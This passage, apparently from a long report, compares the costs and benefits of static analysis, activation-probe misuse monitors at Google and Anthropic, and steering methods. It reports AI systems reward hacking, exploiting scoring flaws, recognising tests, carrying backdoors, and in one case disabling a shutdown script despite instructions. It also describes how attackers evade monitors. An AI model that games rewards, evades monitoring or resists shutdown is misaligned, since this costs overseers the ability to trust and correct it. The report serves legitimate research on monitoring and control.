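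The repeated searches take time and may never finish, so the verifier stops when it reaches a limit. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (2011) reports that checking 100 drivers against 80 rules took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. More than 97% of the 8,000 checks gave a useful answer.

Writing the rules was a large part of the upfront cost, and one senior manager said early on that it took a PhD. The team developed guidelines that made the work easier, and for the version released in 2009, software engineers and interns without training in formal verification wrote or revised about 150 of more than 210 rules. Each rule could apply to thousands of drivers, which spread the cost of writing it. While developing Windows 7, Microsoft ran the verifier after all its other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

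Microsoft could also refuse to certify a driver that failed its checks. Microsoft's *Windows Server Must-Fix Code Analysis and Static Driver Verifier Errors* explains how the company chose compulsory rules for network and storage drivers on Windows Server 2016. The criteria included a low rate of false failures, serious consequences, and evidence from actual crashes. Microsoft tried not to waste companies' time even when it could force them to use the tool.

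After a decade of investment, Microsoft still had difficulty adapting the verifier to new types of driver and to memory errors, according to *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*. Microsoft's *Using Static Driver Verifier to Find Defects in Windows Drivers* says that the company no longer supports the tool and has left it out of the driver kit for Windows 24H2. Its main replacement, CodeQL, lets engineers search code as a database, which makes new checks simple to write.

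Certification still requires static analysis. Microsoft's *CodeQL FAQ* says that any non-graphics driver that runs in kernel mode (the core of Windows) fails if CodeQL finds a "Must-Fix" defect. Microsoft chose these checks because they produced almost no false positives in its tests.

### AI reviewers and static analysis

Static analysis is now common in industry, but it still produces false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined 433 alarms from an analyser used on advertising software at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, and found that 328 (76%) were false. Methods that combined a language model with static analysis removed 94–98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. That would leave 7 to 20 false alarms. If all 105 real alarms remained, 6–16% of the alarms would be false, close to Google's limit of 10%.

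Developers have also quickly taken up AI tools that review code directly. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with 2,590 respondents, 93% had seen comments from an AI review bot on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. But the survey found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of having too much code to review. When asked how they responded to AI comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid, so these tools still take up developers' time.

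Some AI reviewers do better than the tools they replace. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports that engineers on one production line accepted 84% of an AI system's security comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java. The reported improvements imply acceptance rates of about 49% and 39% for the original tool.

Other success rates are harder to interpret. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the home-appliance maker Beko where 73.8% of automated comments were marked as resolved, but someone can close a comment without fixing the fault. Facebook used a stricter measure during code review, counting a warning as acted on only if the developer changed the code so that the warning disappeared.

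Static analysis and language models can also work together. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that automatically approves some of the company's code changes. It combines simple static checks, a predicted risk score, a review by a language model and further automatic tests. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so some of this difference would exist even if its reviews were no better than a person's.

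People are paying less attention to each line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at software projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level on changes made without AI, and to 36% on changes made with it. Code review may therefore become a worse place to show people warnings. If AI agents read the warnings instead, false alarms will use computing time rather than wear out developers' patience, although an agent might damage correct code while trying to fix it.

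### Why developers tolerate so few false alarms

Suppose a developer needs t minutes to examine a warning, a real warning saves the developer v minutes of later work, and a share q of the warnings are false. The average warning then saves (1 − q) × v − t minutes.

If v is 60 minutes and t is 10 minutes, examining warnings saves time until 83% of them are false. If the developer also needs 20 minutes to remember the code, t rises to 30 minutes and the limit falls to 50%. This is one reason overnight reports did so badly. But both limits are far above the 10% that Google allowed and the 30% at which Coverity ran into trouble.

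Part of the explanation is that the developer who examines a warning doesn't receive all the benefit. The bug may never cause a crash, or someone else may have to deal with it. If examining a warning takes 10 minutes and a real one saves this developer only 12 on average, checking warnings is worthwhile only if at most 17% are false alarms. Distrust lowers that limit further, because a developer who expects false alarms may dismiss a real warning and gain nothing from it.

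The central teams at Google and Facebook took over most of the other costs from developers. Suppose Tricorder's staff and computers cost $5 million a year. At 5,000 "Please fix" clicks a day over 250 working days, that is $4 per click. No single product team could have built such a platform for its own use at such a low cost per click.

### What an AI lab would need to copy

In an AI lab, the counterparts of these developers are the people who train models and decide whether to release them. They already look at test results for each candidate version. An interpretability team that puts its findings on a separate dashboard risks repeating Google's first attempt with FindBugs. It would do better to add them to the test results while the training team can still change the model. For example, it could report that activity along the flattery direction has risen sharply since the previous version.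 Like Infer's comments in code review, this would focus on what had just changed.

Even a well-timed warning might be ignored. OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts, and it could also have overridden a warning from the model's internals if the training team had no reason to trust it. Tricorder suggests a way to build that trust, which is to record how often each kind of warning leads someone to change a model and stop showing the kinds that rarely do.

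Monitoring has different users, since its alarms go to safety staff or interrupt customers. Harmful requests are so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber real ones.

A lab can also have one central team build tools for all its models, but it spreads the cost over far fewer decisions. If the team costs $5 million a year and the lab examines 500 candidate versions in that time, each examination costs $10,000. Monitoring runs on every conversation, so it can match or exceed Tricorder's scale.

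Warnings about a model's internals are also harder to check than warnings about code. A programmer can often read the code and see within minutes whether a pointer could be null. If a training team learns that a feature labelled "deception" has become more active, the label may be wrong, or the feature may also respond to harmless fiction about liars. Coverity's customers dismissed real errors they couldn't understand, and training teams may well dismiss these warnings for the same reason.

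Finally, a warning about code usually points to the line that needs changing, and Tricorder can sometimes make the change with one click. A suspicious feature rarely has such a simple fix, so the training team may respond by fine-tuning the model again. Then c_i, the cost of an interpretability-based correction, includes both the investigation and the fine-tuning. Unless the tools greatly shorten the search for a fix, each correction will cost more than before, and the lab can recover its upfront cost only through b, the losses it avoids.

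## Activation probes in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic both run activation probes on their commercial models to catch dangerous requests, such as asking for help with a cyberattack. This is the clearest case so far of interpretability in everyday use, and both companies have published enough figures to estimate what they gained from it.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes the activations at one token, x₁ to x_d, and computes a score:

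z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d + b

The weights w and the constant b are the probe's only learned parameters. A second formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns the score z into an estimated probability that the text is harmful. If a layer had only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights 1.5 and −0.5, and b were −1, then z would be 1.5 and p would be about 0.82.

Training on labelled texts adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty, which is −ln p for a harmful text and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The penalty is largest for confident mistakes. In the example, it would be 0.20 if the text were harmful and 1.70 if it were harmless.

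*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much compute a probe needs on Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. A probe that covers every layer has about 188,000 weights and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. The probe needs far fewer because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed.

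A conversation contains many tokens, so the designer also has to decide how to combine their scores. The simplest method is to average them, but Google found that this can fail badly.

### Google's tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because they resemble questions from security professionals and ordinary programmers. The harmless test data included programming prompts, security questions, and conversations about security that never turned malicious. The harmful data included short requests, conversations that became harmful over several turns, and requests disguised to get past safeguards. Both sets also included very long prompts consisting mostly of computer code, and the long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

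The team trained its main probes without very long prompts, because the activations for such prompts don't fit in the memory of the training chips. Training one probe on them cost 22 times as much. In setting each probe's threshold, the team treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The weighted error in the table combines results from all nine test sets on the same principle.

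| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks missed in very long prompts | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, scores averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Probe using ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reading the text | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

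The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because the scores of the harmless text outweighed those of the attack. For example, if 10 tokens in a 1,000-token prompt each score 5 and the other 990 each score −1, the average is −0.94, so the prompt looks harmless.

The team's preferred design slides a window of ten tokens along the text, takes a weighted average of the scores inside it, and keeps the highest result. In the example, the highest result would be 5. The probe learns which tokens to give more weight. But a long prompt contains hundreds of thousands of windows, and any one of them can set off a false alarm. On very long prompts, a related design that kept the highest single-token scores missed none of the attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

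The team automated part of the design work with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the final one did about as well as the best human designs. Setting up the search took a lot of work, though, partly because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring.

The windowed probe and Flash made different mistakes. On one set of disguised requests the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%, while on another the probe missed 2% and Flash 9%. It therefore makes sense to combine them in a cascade, where the probe settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error are wide and overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the two were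 about equally accurate.

A cascade also deals with the kind of false alarms that made programmers give up on static analysers. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests contain 100 harmful ones. At the error rates in the table, the windowed probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A safety team wouldn't want to read all of those, but a second model can check the flagged requests for a small fraction of the cost of checking every request.

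Google has deployed probes for cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, and the researchers say the paper's findings informed that deployment. However, the published error rates come from test sets, and people who study a monitor to get past it may evade it more often than those rates suggest. The researchers say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt in this way.

### A 40-fold cost cut at Anthropic

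Anthropic started with a monitor that worked but was expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described separate language models that checked requests and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained these models on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system raised computing costs by 23.7% and caused Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

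In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed by training linear probes on about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them harmful. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the main model. For the probes that need the least computation, the researchers gave an illustrative figure of 0.1%, because the real figure depends on confidential details of the model.

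The 2026 system also monitors replies as Claude writes them, which makes training harder. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless words even if only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training penalty towards the places where the score was highest. The probe could then score the opening as harmless without being penalised if the exchange later turned harmful.

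In the finished system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused if blocking had been on.

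The researchers compared how much compute four systems use relative to the older design of separate input and output classifiers. If that design adds 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, the other overheads can be calculated from these ratios.

| System | Cost relative to the older design | Implied overhead on running Claude | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% |
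| One classifier reading request and reply together | 150% | 35.6% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of a very small and a small classifier | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a small classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving is relative to the single classifier, which uses the most compute of the four, and dividing 35.6% by 40 gives 0.9%. Both estimates assume that Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design uses as much compute as the original. They also assume that the traffic and the protected model are similar, since a monitor of the same size adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute. Anthropic gives a figure of about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, so the estimates are close.

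Probes produced only part of this saving. The cascade without a probe had already cut the cost to less than a fifth by using two stages, newer models and more efficient software. Its very small classifier had to read everything and accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, so replacing it with a nearly free probe leaves 23%. The share of traffic sent to the second stage also fell from about 10% to 5.5%, which reduces the remaining cost to about 13%. This matches the eightfold saving the researchers report for adding the probe.

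Probes contributed even less to the fall in refusals. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but its rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused slightly less often than the one with a probe.

Adding a probe improved accuracy. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, the probe alone did almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either. People hired to attack the finished system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found five in 569,000 against the cascade without a probe. That rate is higher, but the difference depends heavily on a single discovery.

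### How strict to make the alarm

Anthropic later used probes to monitor for cyber misuse. In April 2026, it gave a limited group of security partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and used probes to watch for three categories of risky use. Anthropic didn't block anything, because the partners needed the model for defensive work that can look like an attack.

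Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that a probe screens all its traffic for cyber misuse and a trained classifier checks whatever the probe flags. If both flag a request as risky, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead. In one set of hacking tests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though on average only after 27 turns.

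Fable 5 also had safeguards for biology, chemistry and AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that together they interrupted users about 5% of the time, a hundred times the rate of the system on Sonnet 4.5. A writer for Understanding AI was switched to the weaker model after asking "What is protein?", according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that it expected many false alarms in biology and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Classifiers for Claude Opus 5, a later model that Anthropic had not trained on cyber tasks, triggered 85% less often, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*.

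The cost of a false alarm therefore depends on what the company does with it. Escalating to a second classifier uses a little computing, but a block or a switch to a weaker model can lose a customer. Anthropic's overhead of about 1% doesn't include the cost of lost customers.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company best known for online shopping, uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that it can remove them before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies built the system. They couldn't train the probes on real customers' data for privacy reasons, so they trained them on artificial messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones.

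These probes read Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Rakuten runs alongside the model that answers the customer, so the company has to pay extra to run it. The system was still 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini to look for personal data and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. It scored 96% on F1, a measure that falls if a detector misses real cases or raises false alarms. Llama scored 51% when the researchers simply asked it to find the personal data.

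Fine-tuning was a stronger competitor. A fine-tuned model considerably smaller than Llama found as many items as the best probe when each match had to be exact, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice for some purposes. But it argues that once the extra model needed for probes is running, a company can add a probe for another kind of data at almost no extra running cost and without affecting the existing probes. Rakuten's choice makes most sense if it expects to need several probes.

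The probes at Rakuten used features from a sparse autoencoder, which worked better than raw activations when the messages changed from artificial to real. But in Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said probes on raw activations had done better in many other cases. She attributed Rakuten's result to noisy training data. A company with clean training data may therefore have no reason to pay for an autoencoder.

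### Catching models that cheat

AI agents sometimes get a reward without doing the task properly, for example by finding the answers to a test. Researchers call this reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports it in 50–96% of attempts by three leading open models on three common benchmarks. Its broad definition includes cases where a model was told to solve the problem independently but copied a solution from memory.

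The researchers looked for an internal sign of reward hacking using simple artificial examples of code. They averaged the activations for each kind of example and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that lay furthest along it. They found one about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests and another about an AI system that hid information to cheat at its task. This suggests the direction represents something like gaming a measure, rather than just a quirk of the code examples.

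Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes also worked well on data outside their training set. It considers using a second model too slow and expensive for monitoring at scale. An agent can produce a million tokens in a long task. At the price used earlier, $2 per million tokens, having a second model read 100,000 such tasks would cost $200,000, while a probe on the agent's own activations would cost almost nothing to run.

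False alarms are also less of a problem here than in misuse monitoring, because cheating is common. If half of 1,000 attempts involve cheating, a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about five false alarms alongside several hundred real ones. A lab could use the alarms to stop a training run or repair a task that rewards cheating. Goodfire was still researching how well such measures work, and it has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells interpretability tools.

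### Why the companies paid

Google and Anthropic had both decided to monitor for misuse before they turned to probes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cite the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which describe how AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and conclude that developers need to keep that risk acceptably low. Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests wasn't enough, because determined users could get around the refusals. The realistic alternative was to have a second language model read the traffic, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* warns that this could double the cost if the second model were as capable as the first. The break-even rule favours a probe most when it replaces a monitor this expensive.

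The upfront cost was low by comparison. Anthropic already had a constitution, a way of generating labelled examples and a collection of past attacks. The probe needed only about a quarter of the training examples, because adding more didn't help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, although only three were core contributors to the probes. Even if all 29 had worked on nothing else for a year, at the $500,000 each assumed earlier, the cost would have been $14.5 million. Compared with the cascade without a probe, the final system saves about 5.8% of the cost of running Claude, so it would recover the $14.5 million once Anthropic had spent about $250 million running the protected models, a modest amount for a leading AI company.

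Monitoring also helped Anthropic sell a model that it might otherwise have restricted. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, and differs mainly in its safeguards. Probes are only one part of those safeguards, so not all of Fable 5's revenue is due to them, but even a small share of it could be worth more than the computing they save.

### Do probes count as interpretability?

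A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it is strong evidence about interpretability. A probe is an ordinary classifier that takes activations as its input. Researchers can train one without knowing what each activation represents or how the model uses it. Some of AlphaEvolve's later probe designs included comments about "Holographic Attention" and other ideas that the researchers found hard to understand, but they could still choose between designs by their error rates.

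Another of Anthropic's experiments supports the sceptic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of a model to classify prompts, reusing the computation in all the earlier layers. The retrained layer needed only about one layer's worth of extra computation, and it slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the running cost. Like a probe, this form of fine-tuning saved money by not processing the same text twice, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works.

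The people who build these tools use a broader definition of interpretability. Anthropic describes its probes as building on its interpretability research, and Mark Bissell of Goodfire told Latent Space that 50 people in the field would probably give 50 definitions of the term. Probes count as interpretability-based control because they read a model's internal states to control its behaviour. But their demands on a lab are much closer to those of fine-tuning than to those of investigating why a model misbehaves. Goodfire's work on reward hacking falls in between, because the researchers tried to find out what their direction meant before relying on it.

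The better reply to the sceptic is that money spent on probes also buys things other methods need. To run a probe on live traffic, a company needs serving software that can read activations, sets of labelled examples, and experience with how internal signals fail. Once it has these for detecting misuse, it can spend little more to test a probe that detects flattery or cheating. Safety staff who have seen probes work may also be more willing to fund other uses of activations.

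This helps most if the next project is another probe, which needs nearly the same equipment. It helps less with steering, which also has to write changes back into the model while it runs, or with a sparse autoencoder, which needs far more data. Anthropic's probe only has to keep one running number between tokens, while Goodfire's autoencoder for Kimi K2 required terabytes of stored activations.

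## Steering with sparse autoencoders compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A probe doesn't change a model's replies. A developer who wants to change them can steer the model, fine-tune it, or write an instruction such as "don't flatter the user" in the system prompt, the text a model reads before each conversation. Writing the instruction takes minutes and no special tools, so prompting is an even easier alternative to interpretability than fine-tuning. Steering with a sparse autoencoder takes the most upfront work, because somebody has to train a second network before making the first edit.

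### How a sparse autoencoder learns features and changes them

Let x be the list of activations at one layer for one token. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, has a fixed direction dᵢ for each feature and a constant d₀, and it rebuilds the activations by adding them up:

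x̂ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared distance between x and x̂ measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The rest of the loss is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

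Suppose x is (3, 4), d₀ is zero, and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly by using the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or the third alone with strength 5. The total strength is 7 with two directions and 5 with one, so the penalty favours using the third alone. If flattering replies often push the activations along (0.6, 0.8), training can produce a flattery feature without anyone specifying it in advance.

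The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate how strong a feature is. In this example, with λ at 0.1, a strength of 4.95 gives a slightly lower total than the correct value of 5. The Gemma Scope autoencoders use a design called JumpReLU, which avoids this by penalising the number of active features instead of their strength.

To steer with feature i, the developer replaces its strength fᵢ with a chosen value s, so the activations become x + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ. In the example, setting the last feature to zero turns (3, 4) into (0, 0), and setting it to 10 gives (6, 8). This adds only the change in that feature to the original activations, so it preserves anything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

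A sparse autoencoder's training objective does not measure whether changing a feature changes what the model writes. A feature may be active whenever a text mentions a bridge and still have little effect on what the model writes next. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. Checking these connections could shorten the search for a useful feature, but a developer would still have to test the candidates.

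### Prompting wins the direct comparison

*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, compared these approaches on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method couldn't score well by making the model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

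On average, prompting scored about 0.89 for steering, LoRA 0.62 and sparse autoencoders 0.17. The autoencoders were also worse at detecting concepts than difference-in-means, a much simpler method that subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

The comparison favors prompting because every concept in it has a short name that is easy to put in a prompt. It also put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage by relying on automatic labels for their features, some of which are wrong. When researchers use labelled examples to choose and relabel the features, autoencoders come close to LoRA's score. But the main attraction of autoencoders was that they found features without labelled examples, and a developer who has such examples can train a LoRA add-on on them directly. Under the break-even rule, if an autoencoder only matches fine-tuning,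 b is zero and the developer still has to pay F.

In July 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, who had worked on the benchmark, reviewed newer steering methods in *On representation steering*. They had narrowed the gap with prompting but still trailed it. Wu also questioned the common claim that steering is worthwhile because it uses little memory and computation. In a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, a 100-token instruction adds roughly 2.5% to the memory that a 7-billion-parameter model uses for the conversation, while a steering vector adds 0.02%. Wu estimated that even a 400-token instruction adds well under 1% to the computation in a conversation of that length. Steering also requires engineers to store extra files and fit them into the serving software, so the memory saved may not justify their time.

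In a product, a user can write a message that overrides or dilutes the developer's prompt, but can't so easily undo a change to the model's activations. Wu describes Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), a method that trains an edit to the activations. In tests of suppressing a concept, RePS matched the standard training objective on Gemma 2 and beat it on the larger Gemma 3 models. It also resisted jailbreaks that defeated prompting. This resistance is the best argument for steering in a product on grounds of quality, although fine-tuning doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt either.

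*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) rates these and other ways of adapting a model on eight criteria, using evidence from earlier research. It distinguishes three kinds of steering by how the developer gets the direction: from the difference between contrasting examples, by training it, or from a dictionary of features such as a sparse autoencoder.

| Method | Reliability | Changes only the target behaviour | Computing needed | Data needed | Easy to reverse |
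|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good | Good |
| Steering with a difference between examples | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Steering with a trained direction | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed | Good |
| Steering with a feature dictionary | Mixed | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |

The ratings deliberately leave out differences in performance, so they don't contradict AxBench. But they suggest that the kind of steering with the highest upfront cost offers little extra benefit, since a developer can get an equally reversible edit from a few dozen contrasting examples and some subtraction.

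### What else steering changes

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt the good scores for changing only the target behaviour in *STEERINGSAFETY*, a benchmark first published as SteeringControl. They tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In each experiment, they tried to change one kind of behaviour, such as hallucination or social bias, and then measured the other behaviours on 17 datasets. All five methods compute directions from example texts, and none uses an autoencoder.

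The researchers call the unintended changes entanglement. To measure it, they square the change in the model's score on each dataset outside the target, average the squares and take the square root. If steering improves the target behaviour by 20 points and typically shifts the others by 4, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is 5.

Results varied widely with the target behaviour. For bias, 13 of the 15 combinations of method and model had a ratio above 1, and the best reached 8.7. For hallucination, which product teams care about a lot, only two of the 15 had a ratio above 1, and four had negative ratios because steering made hallucinations worse. Social behaviours were especially easy to disturb. For example, when Siu and colleagues steered models towards answering harmful requests, the models also became more sycophantic.

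Some side effects would be hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma's political answers lean further left and Llama's further right. Conditional steering, which is meant to limit such damage by editing the activations only when a condition is met, left Llama partly jailbroken and much more biased.

Reasoning looked safe, with entanglement below 2% in every case, but the tests of reasoning were multiple-choice. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, found in November 2026 that such tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. The researchers were trying to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering with a direction taken from a published probe worked no better than steering with random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but somebody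 worried about a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

Fine-tuning also has side effects, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed, but labs already have tests and staff for finding them. A team that wants to steer has to rerun those tests at each strength it considers, which adds to c_i.

### Why not train for the behaviour directly?

An obvious objection to steering is that developers adjust a few activations by hand in a model that learned automatically from enormous amounts of data. To change the model's behaviour, they could instead find better data or change the reward, and let training determine which internal changes are needed.

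Training doesn't always produce what the developer intended, as the OLMo 3 case showed. A model can learn to get a high reward without learning the goal the reward was meant to teach.

Some changes are also easier to express in the model's own concepts than in words or examples. A developer may want less condescending replies, for instance, but struggle to write a rule for that or collect clean data. The model may already have learned a concept that fits. This argument is strongest for autoencoder features, because a vector computed from contrasting examples still depends on somebody choosing the examples, as fine-tuning does. Such a vector may still generalise better than fine-tuning on the same examples, because a single direction has less capacity to fit their quirks.

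Steering and fine-tuning are also more similar than they look. LoRA fine-tuning adds γBAx to a layer's output, where x here is the layer's input. At rank 1, A is a single row, so Ax is one number, and LoRA pushes the output along the direction B with a strength that depends on the input, whereas a steering vector always pushes with the same strength. But language models usually have a few directions along which the activations are very large and almost constant. If A aligns with one of these directions, Ax can stay within about 6% of a fixed value, and LoRA then behaves almost exactly like a steering vector.

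A developer can write a steering vector into a LoRA adapter without any training, then run it on ordinary software for serving LoRA models. This avoids building special tools to edit activations, which was one of the large items in F. The workaround is awkward, though, and requires some knowledge of the model's internals.

Researchers recently asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, better at mathematics. They mentioned that the model might be getting stuck in loops, but not how to fix this. Astra succeeded by writing a short program that changed the model's weights without further training. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that this edit was equivalent to steering, although a widely read blog post had presented it as a new way of programming neural networks. Astra had confirmed that the small model was repeating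 itself, generated pairs of short texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them, and built it into the weights. Training one extra vector to control the edit's strength in each context improved the result further.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) also gives evidence against the idea that directions correspond to concepts. A single trained vector steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two vectors that each worked for their own task steered the model towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so the experiments don't show how often it happens by accident. But they mean a developer can't assume that doubling a "less flattery" vector gives twice as much of the same change, or that two safe edits remain safe together.

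Hewitt adds that directions found by training steer better than those computed from differences in averages. If that is right, the best steering vectors come from choosing data, defining an objective and training a small number of parameters. A lab that already does this with LoRA has little reason to switch to steering vectors unless the smaller edit behaves better.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

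Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a lab losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them, then gave them lower priority in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, explains why.

The team had judged its autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Better designs improved that score, but nobody knew how much the improvement mattered, or how small the error had to be before the features became useful. The team learned more from trying practical tasks. It had predicted that a probe based on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Results were also poor for unlearning, which means making a model forget hazardous knowledge.

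Autoencoders helped researchers discover things they hadn't known to look for, such as a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. But when the team already knew what it wanted to study, building a dataset for that purpose worked better. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in it. A lab correcting a known fault such as flattery is in the situation where the team found autoencoders least helpful.

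Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers there subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Steering suited this problem better than prompting, because an instruction saying "this is not a test" was unlikely to show how the model behaves outside tests. But autoencoder features, despite years of work on them, did no better than simple steering vectors. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, used the same case to argue for simple methods in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

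The team now recommends starting with the cheapest method. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Examining the internals of such a large model would have been expensive, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it had also been told to finish a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation.

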